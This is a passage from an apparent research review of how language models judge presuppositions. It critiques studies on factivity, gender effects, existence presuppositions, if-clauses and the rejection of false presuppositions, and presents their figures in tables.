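**Genre and factivity.** Most of the models agreed with readers more closely on fiction and telephone conversations than on news. Llama 3.3's correlation with readers was 0.61 for the Wall Street Journal, 0.76 for fiction and 0.77 for conversations. Mistral showed almost no difference between genres, and Llama 3.2's correlation was lowest for conversations, at 0.17. The genres also contain different verbs, so style may not be the cause.

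All six models agreed with readers less on factive verbs than on nonfactive ones. The gap was small for Llama 3.1 (correlations of 0.69 and 0.73) and large for Mixtral (0.44 and 0.65). Part of the gap may be statistical, because readers rated most factive verbs near the top of the scale, and a correlation tends to be lower when the ratings vary little.

**Trigger type.** On NOPE, with examples and context, Phi 4 had the highest macro F1 of the six models for change-of-state verbs (0.58), aspectual verbs (0.52) and clause-embedding verbs (0.62). Llama 3.1, a much larger model, scored 0.38, 0.39 and 0.51. Comparing models on the same trigger is safer than comparing scores across triggers, because macro F1 depends heavily on the mix of labels.

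**Gender.** In Atwell and colleagues' tests on the CommitmentBank, agreement was lower when the verb's subject was female in 21 of the 24 combinations of model and prompt, tied in one, and higher in two. Their report that it was "consistently" lower is therefore slightly too strong. Mixtral showed the largest gap, with correlations of 0.45 for female subjects and 0.72 for male ones when the prompt had examples and context. The passages also differ in more than gender, so the cause could be their verbs or genres.

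To control for this, the researchers replaced "someone" in MegaVeridicality sentences with "a man" or "a woman" and tested GPT-3 (the 2022 version, text-davinci-003). The model's rank correlation with the original human ratings was 0.43 for "someone", 0.14 for "a man" and 0.10 for "a woman", so replacing "someone" lowered the correlation much more than changing the gender did. GPT-3's accuracy on the three versions was 36, 30 and 28 percent, close to the 33 percent expected from guessing among three labels. The experiment is better evidence that GPT-3 was unstable than that it treated women differently, and it doesn't explain the gap in the six newer models. A better test would change the gender in the CommitmentBank passages themselves and have people rate both versions.

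### Existence presuppositions, with and without training

Wörgötter and colleagues compared DeBERTa with Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, which they tested both with prompts and after training on NLI data. Because the prompted models failed so many controls, they limited the main analysis of those models to affirmative hypotheses, such as "There was at least one unicorn". This restriction doesn't solve the problem, since the prompted models also failed affirmative controls for questions and modals.

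The main test used ten determiners, from "every" and "both" to "some" and "no", with nouns for real things, such as "student", and fictional ones, such as "unicorn". The table shows how often each model inferred that the things mentioned existed.

| Model | Real nouns (%) | Fictional nouns (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 82.8 | 77.6 |
| Llama, prompted | 81.4 | 75.8 |
| Llama, prompted with examples | 67.1 | 43.1 |
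| Llama, trained on NLI | 82.1 | 68.5 |
| Gemma, prompted | 92.3 | 88.8 |
| Gemma, prompted with examples | 79.8 | 77.3 |
| Gemma, trained on NLI | 86.5 | 80.8 |

Every model was more likely to infer that students exist than that unicorns do, and one would expect the same of human readers. But the researchers collected no human ratings, so we can't tell whether readers would show a gap of 4 points or 24.

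The trained models also distinguished the determiners more systematically. After sentences with "no", they inferred existence less than 6 percent of the time. Wörgötter and colleagues conclude that NLI training brought out a sensitivity that the models already had. That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training, because the prompted models had been tuned to follow instructions, while the trained ones started from versions without that tuning.

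A second experiment put a line of context before sentences about fictional beings. After "There is a world where unicorns were fictional", prompted Llama gave the existence hypothesis a probability of 0.04 to 0.19, depending on the environment, while prompted Gemma gave it 0.30 to 0.77 and trained Llama 0.10 to 0.23. When the context said unicorns were real, prompted Llama gave it 0.85 to 0.88. A model that projected every presupposition regardless of context wouldn't have changed its answer. But a model could have rejected the hypothesis from the context line alone. Replacing the sentence after it with one about students would show how much of the drop comes from the context.

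### Likelihood ratings for if-sentences

Azin and colleagues' 90 sentences pair each of 30 things a person might have, from a smartphone to a boat, with three if-clauses. One if-clause is relevant to the thing ("If Jack is a scuba diver, he will bring his wetsuit"), one is somewhat relevant (he likes swimming), and one is irrelevant (he likes coffee). Sixty people rated how likely the person was to have the thing. Another sixty rated the same sentences with a line of background added, such as "Jack is from Ottawa".

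Qwen2.5-7B (2024) matched readers most closely, with rank correlations of 0.25 without background and 0.38 with it. Llama-3.1-8B (2024) reached 0.21 and 0.30. Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) had a significant correlation only with background, at 0.26, and GPT-5 had no significant correlation in either condition. These differences are less certain than they look. With 90 items, a correlation must reach about 0.21 to be significant, so Llama's score without background barely qualified, and GPT-5 may have narrowly missed. The 95 percent interval around Qwen's 0.38 runs from roughly 0.19 to 0.54, which includes its 0.25 without background. Each model also gave only one sampled answer per item, and the resulting random variation tends to lower correlations.

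A bigger concern is that the likelihood scale may not have measured projection. According to the theory behind the study, a listener has no reason to think that Sara has a wetsuit only if she likes coffee, so they should conclude that she has one either way. Irrelevant if-clauses should therefore get the highest ratings. GPT-5 and Gemini did rate them highest, but human readers rated them lowest.

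The ratings from the preliminary study help explain this, because they measure how likely someone with a given characteristic is to have the thing, without any trigger sentence. The table compares their averages with ratings of the if-sentences without background. The readers' averages are calculated from the study's regression results, with equal weight for common, less common and rare possessions.

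| Source of the ratings | Relevant | Somewhat relevant | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, no trigger | 5.52 | 4.38 | 2.76 |
| People, if-sentence | 5.25 | 5.05 | 4.46 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, if-sentence | 6.37 | 6.20 | 6.03 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, if-sentence | 5.60 | 4.83 | 5.17 |
| GPT-5, if-sentence | 5.83 | 5.93 | 6.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, if-sentence | 6.60 | 6.53 | 6.93 |

With an irrelevant if-clause, people's ratings were 1.7 points higher for the if-sentence than for plausibility alone. The difference was 0.7 points for somewhat relevant clauses and slightly negative for relevant ones. So the trigger seemed to affect readers, most strongly where the theory predicts. This is hard to see in the raw ratings because they also reflect how likely a coffee drinker is to own a wetsuit.

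The comparison is rough because different people took part and the preliminary questions presented the characteristic as a fact, while an if-clause leaves it open. The paper also gives the preliminary scale as 1 to 7 in one place and 0 to 7 in another.

Some readers may also have been reacting to how odd the sentences were. In *If Probable, Then Acceptable?* (2025), people rated conditionals as less acceptable on average when the if-clause was irrelevant to the main clause (−0.25) than when it supported the main clause (0.19). "If Sara likes coffee, she will buy a wetsuit" would be a useful control, since it is just as odd but doesn't presuppose that she already has one.

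Qwen's higher correlation may therefore mean only that it was better at judging who owns what. GPT-5's ratings fit the theory's prediction better, although GPT-5 probably gave too little weight to plausibility. A tester who also asked the models the preliminary questions could measure how much the trigger raised each model's ratings and compare those increases with the human ones.

The study's description of its reasoning results also needs correcting. According to its table, all four models' total scores on a checklist of good reasoning fell with background, by between 7.4 and 11.8 points. The text states that background generally improved the scores, especially Llama's and Qwen's for accuracy and handling presuppositions, but in the table Llama's accuracy score fell by 14.0 points and Qwen's score for handling presuppositions fell by 15.4. Only coherence improved for every model.

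The totals fell partly because items with background had an extra category, use of context, on which the models scored 12 to 30 percent. On the four shared categories, the average change was −0.2 points for GPT-5, −2.6 for Llama, −4.9 for Gemini and −6.9 for Qwen. Reversing the table's signs would make it match the text, but the category scores would then no longer fit the totals, so the error is probably in the text. Background therefore didn't improve the scores overall. The small declines may have another cause, because the prompt with background also had different instructions, in which the model had to imagine a game with name cards.

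### Judging a presupposition and challenging a false one

Recognising what a sentence presupposes is a different skill from objecting when the presupposition is false. A model asked whether the audience clapped after a politician spoke at a rival party's conference may recognise that the question presupposes a speech and still answer without pointing out that there was none. Sieker and Zarrieß compared models' replies to German questions of this kind with the same models' judgments of whether a given reply had accepted the false claim. The replies came from earlier studies, including Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß (2025), in *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High*. On the conference questions, Llama-3-8B (2024) rejected the false claim in 16 percent of its replies but judged 44 percent of replies correctly. GPT-4o (2024) did about equally well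 at both tasks, rejecting the claim in 84 percent of its replies and judging 78 percent correctly. On a second set of false political claims, GPT-4o rejected 38 percent and judged 63 percent of replies correctly. The judging prompt gives the model the false claim, so the task doesn't test whether the model can identify a presupposition. The replying task also depends on knowing the facts. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) found that reasoning improves factual accuracy on questions that take a claim for granted. When the wording presupposed the claim most strongly, GPT-OSS 20B (2025) was right 45 percent of the time without reasoning and 55 percent with a medium amount. None of these figures measures projection, and a model that is good at NLI items about "stop" may still fail to correct a user's false presupposition.

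### Models released in 2026

No published study appears to have tested presupposition judgments on a model released in 2026. The closest study, by Cao and colleagues, covers eight other kinds of inference about meaning. On English items written for the test, Gemini-3.5-Flash (2026) averaged 97 percent and DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) 88 percent, compared with 58 percent for Llama-3-8B (2024). On items based on existing dialogue, the averages were 86, 69 and 44 percent, respectively.

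With gaps this large, the failures of small models from 2023 to 2025 are poor evidence of how current models would perform. Good results on irony and indirect requests don't show that a model handles presupposition, because it can recognise sarcasm and still mishandle "didn't realize". Repeating the older tests would be cheap, since Azin and colleagues have published their sentences and estimate that 360 answers from a large commercial model cost about 14 Canadian dollars.
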